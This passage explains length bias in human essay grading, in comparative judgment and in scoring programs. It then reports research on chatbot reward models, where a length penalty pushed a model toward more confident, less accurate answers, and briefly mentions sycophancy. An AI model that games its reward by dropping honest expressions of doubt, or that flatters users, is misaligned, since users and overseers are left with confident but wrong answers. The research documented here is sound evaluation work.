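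A study by Duolingo, which makes an online English test, examined only time limits, giving adults writing in a second language either 5 or 20 minutes. Those with 20 minutes wrote twice as many words and scored slightly higher, but their scores were no more reliable and didn't match results on other tests, such as IELTS, any better. Duolingo concluded that four 5-minute tasks are more useful than one 20-minute task. It has an interest in that conclusion because short tests are convenient to sell. The study's summary also doesn't include how closely scores followed length in either condition.

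Several short tasks would solve part of the problem, because averaging scores over four questions reduces the effect of getting a lucky one. But if graders reward length itself, averaging doesn't reduce the advantage of a student who habitually writes a lot.

The equivalent for labelers is more time per pair, or reference material for checking responses. More time doesn't seem to be enough, since PRIMEAPE's unhurried annotators still preferred longer responses overall. A verified answer or a source document might help more, because labelers could use it to spot errors in the extra paragraphs of a long response.

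### Comparative judgment

In comparative judgment, judges see two essays at a time and choose the better one instead of scoring each essay. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale. In a common version of the model, the difference between two essays on the scale is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. An essay that wins 60 percent of its comparisons with another is ahead by log(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41.

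Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, write that the method "eliminates certain scorer biases" and may require less training. The main bias it eliminates is strictness. Suppose a judge privately marks every essay h points too low. In a comparison between essays A and B, the error cancels:

(quality of A − h) − (quality of B − h) = quality of A − quality of B

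A preference for length doesn't cancel, because the essays differ in length. If a judge adds b points per word, the perceived difference is

quality of A − quality of B + b × (length of A − length of B)

Using more judges doesn't help if most of them share a preference for longer essays. If judges choose a 300-word essay over an equally good 200-word one 60 percent of the time, ten judgments might well come out even or favor the shorter essay, but a thousand would almost certainly place the longer one higher. The extra judgments would make the scale more reliable without removing the bias toward length.

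The method has usually been reliable. Steedle and Ferrara got a reliability of about .89 for argumentative essays by American high school students, and their results correlated at about .66 with rubric scores for the same essays. Errors in the rubric scores would explain part of the disagreement, but the judges may also have valued different things. Neither figure shows how much the judges relied on length.

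It is also unclear whether comparative judgement is reliable because judges compare essays. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, consider other explanations: each essay gets many judges, each decision is simpler than choosing a score, and a statistical model combines the results, whereas an ordinary grader's score usually goes straight to the student. Test makers could get some of these advantages by having several people grade every essay in the usual way.

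The main drawback of comparative judgment is the labor it takes. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues, in *Predicting Initial Essay Quality Scores to Increase the Efficiency of Comparative Judgment*, note that judges must make many comparisons before the results are reliable. If each of 1,000 essays needs 20 comparisons, judges have to make 10,000 decisions, each between two essays, whereas giving every essay two ordinary scores takes 2,000 readings. De Vrindt and colleagues proposed predicting the essays' quality before the judges start. Since programs that predict human scores often rely on length, their predictions could be poor starting points for good short essays.

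Students and teachers also get less information from a rank than from marks on a rubric. *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists this among the concerns about the method in England, because teachers use detailed marks to plan lessons and decide whether to challenge a result. Other concerns are that comparisons might be mentally tiring and work less well for new examiners. Researchers there are still investigating alternatives to having one examiner mark each essay, and Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, examined paired comparisons, ranking several essays at once, and assigning only a broad level.

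Another approach is to have graders compare every essay with a few benchmark essays of known quality. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* describes research comparing this procedure with holistic impressions and analytic checklists. Using benchmarks requires far fewer comparisons, but the choice of benchmarks matters, because if the best one is also the longest, graders can match essays by length.

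Preference labeling is a form of comparative judgment, usually with fewer judgments per text. Like other comparative judgment, it reduces the effect of some workers being stricter than others, but it doesn't correct for a preference for longer texts that workers share. JudgmentBench's direct comparisons are the closest 2026 test of this, and longer documents had their clearest advantage in those comparisons.

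### Correcting for length in scoring programs

Developers of scoring programs can leave word count out, limit the credit for it, or subtract its estimated effect. Fully excluding length is hard because other features can carry the same information, as e-rater's measures of organization and development did.

In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) studied the influence of essay length on scoring programs based on neural networks, which learn their own features from text. Length and score had an average correlation of .70 in a collection of essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, and .59 in a collection written for the TOEFL.

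Several earlier programs had processed an essay word by word, added up the results and divided by the number of words. Jeon and Strube instead divided by the average length of essays on the same question. If that average is 300 words, the result for a 150-word essay is about half what ordinary averaging would give, so it still reflects the essay's shorter length.

On the American essays, this change raised the program's agreement with human graders from .736 to .766, about the same as more complicated neural networks achieved. It didn't help on the TOEFL essays. Jeon and Strube took this as evidence that the earlier programs might owe some of their success to length.

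But about 70 percent of the improvement came from just one of the eight American questions, where agreement rose from .536 to .706. That question had an unusually weak correlation between length and score, so it is odd that information about length helped most there. When Jeon and Strube used a large pretrained language model instead of the simpler network, the same change made almost no difference on either collection. This could mean that the language model didn't need information about length, or that it had already learned to estimate it.

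Their remedy was to add a measure of content. The program compared the words in a new essay with the words in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all words of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a word's share of all the words in, say, the high-scoring essays, and q is its share in the new essay. If the shares match for every word, the divergence is zero. If a word makes up 2 percent of the high-scoring essays but 1 percent of the new one, it adds .02 × log 2, or about .014.

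Adding this measure improved the program on both collections. With the language model, agreement on the American essays rose from .767 to .786, and the share of TOEFL essays placed at the right level rose from 71.8 to 72.8 percent.

But this doesn't remove the effect of length. Jeon and Strube added the content measure to the version of the program that already had information about length. The measure probably depends on length too, since a short essay has room for fewer different words and will lack many that appear in the high-scoring group. Jeon and Strube also judged success by agreement with human graders. If those graders overvalue length, a program that ignores it will agree with them less often, even if its scores are fairer.

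Subtracting the effect of length can also remove credit for better content. Scores on the 2005 SAT essay rose by about 1.3 points per 100 words. Suppose that 0.5 of those points came from graders' bias and the other 0.8 from better content. A program that subtracted the full 1.3 points per 100 words would make short and long essays score the same on average, but it would take 0.8 points too many from an essay that was 100 words longer than average.

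To choose the right size of correction, a test maker would have to know how much of the link between length and grades is bias, and researchers have not agreed on that. For the German and Swiss essays, the correction should probably be no larger than the 0.36 points per 100 words that remained among equally proficient students. Even that would be too much if the longer essays were better in ways that the measure of proficiency missed.

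A cap avoids some of this by giving no extra credit beyond a certain length. On the GCSE literature exam, marks stopped rising at about 700 words, so a cap there would barely lower the marks of good essays, but it would do nothing about padding in the shorter essays that most students write.

### Length correction and its side effects in chatbots

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a method for ranking chatbots introduced in 2024, applies a similar correction. A language model compares a chatbot's responses with those of a reference chatbot, and a statistical model estimates how often the first chatbot would have won if the responses had been equally long. This makes it harder for a developer to climb the ranking just by making responses longer. Like subtracting length from essay scores, the correction can also take credit away from longer responses that won by answering more of the question.

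Developers can also correct for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can push a chatbot toward other ways of getting high ratings. They trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to score well with a reward model, and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. They ran the training four times each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

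| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | .80 | .84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The strong penalty shortened responses by about a sixth, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they were, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

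Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words and that reward models tend to prefer confident responses. A model trained to be brief can therefore increase its reward in two ways by leaving out "I'm not certain, but." This would explain the fairly small rise in confidence, but it less clearly explains the large fall in accuracy. Short responses may have left the model less room to work out an answer, in which case brevity itself lowered accuracy. Penalizing length while holding expressed confidence constant would help separate these explanations.

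They also found that a correction can look successful when it isn't. They tested a published method from 2025 that estimates how rewards rise with length and removes that trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from .316 to .037 on one set of prompts. But that figure combined responses to different prompts, and a chatbot's training depends on which response to the *same* prompt gets the higher reward. A small invented example shows the difference:

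| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 2 |
| Easy | 200 | 0 |
| Hard | 300 | 3 |
| Hard | 400 | 1 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between length and reward is zero. Yet the shorter response to each prompt gets the higher reward, so training on these rewards would teach a chatbot to write shorter responses. Similarly, four of the reward models favored shorter responses to the same prompt after the correction, and for three of them this was stronger than their original length preference. On a set of math problems, all five favored longer responses. The correction lowered one model's accuracy at picking the best of several solutions by 3.6 percentage points.

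Lamparth and colleagues also prove mathematically that tests on a fixed collection of responses can't always reveal such failures. They construct four chatbots that start with different habits and train with the same corrected reward model. The reward model's results on the fixed collection are identical in all four cases. After training, one chatbot improves without side effects, one improves but picks up another bad habit, one picks up a bad habit without improving, and one becomes worse because the correction removed too much. The tests can miss these failures because training changes what a chatbot writes, so the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike those in the collection.

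The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The only full demonstration with a language model used one small chatbot and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues also checked for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and found no significant change under the length penalty. There was some reason to expect a change, because in 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

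Papers on correcting biases mostly don't measure these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 of them. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting two whose methods Lamparth and colleagues retested. Twelve others measured an improvement in the responses that a chatbot or selection method produced, but didn't check enough other habits to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of those responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend examining the chatbot's responses after a correction, including how confident and how sycophantic they are.

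Essay tests could have a similar problem. If a program stopped rewarding length but still rewarded long words, coaches would probably tell students to use more of them. Test makers would need to score new essays by students who knew about the change to find out whether it had improved the writing.
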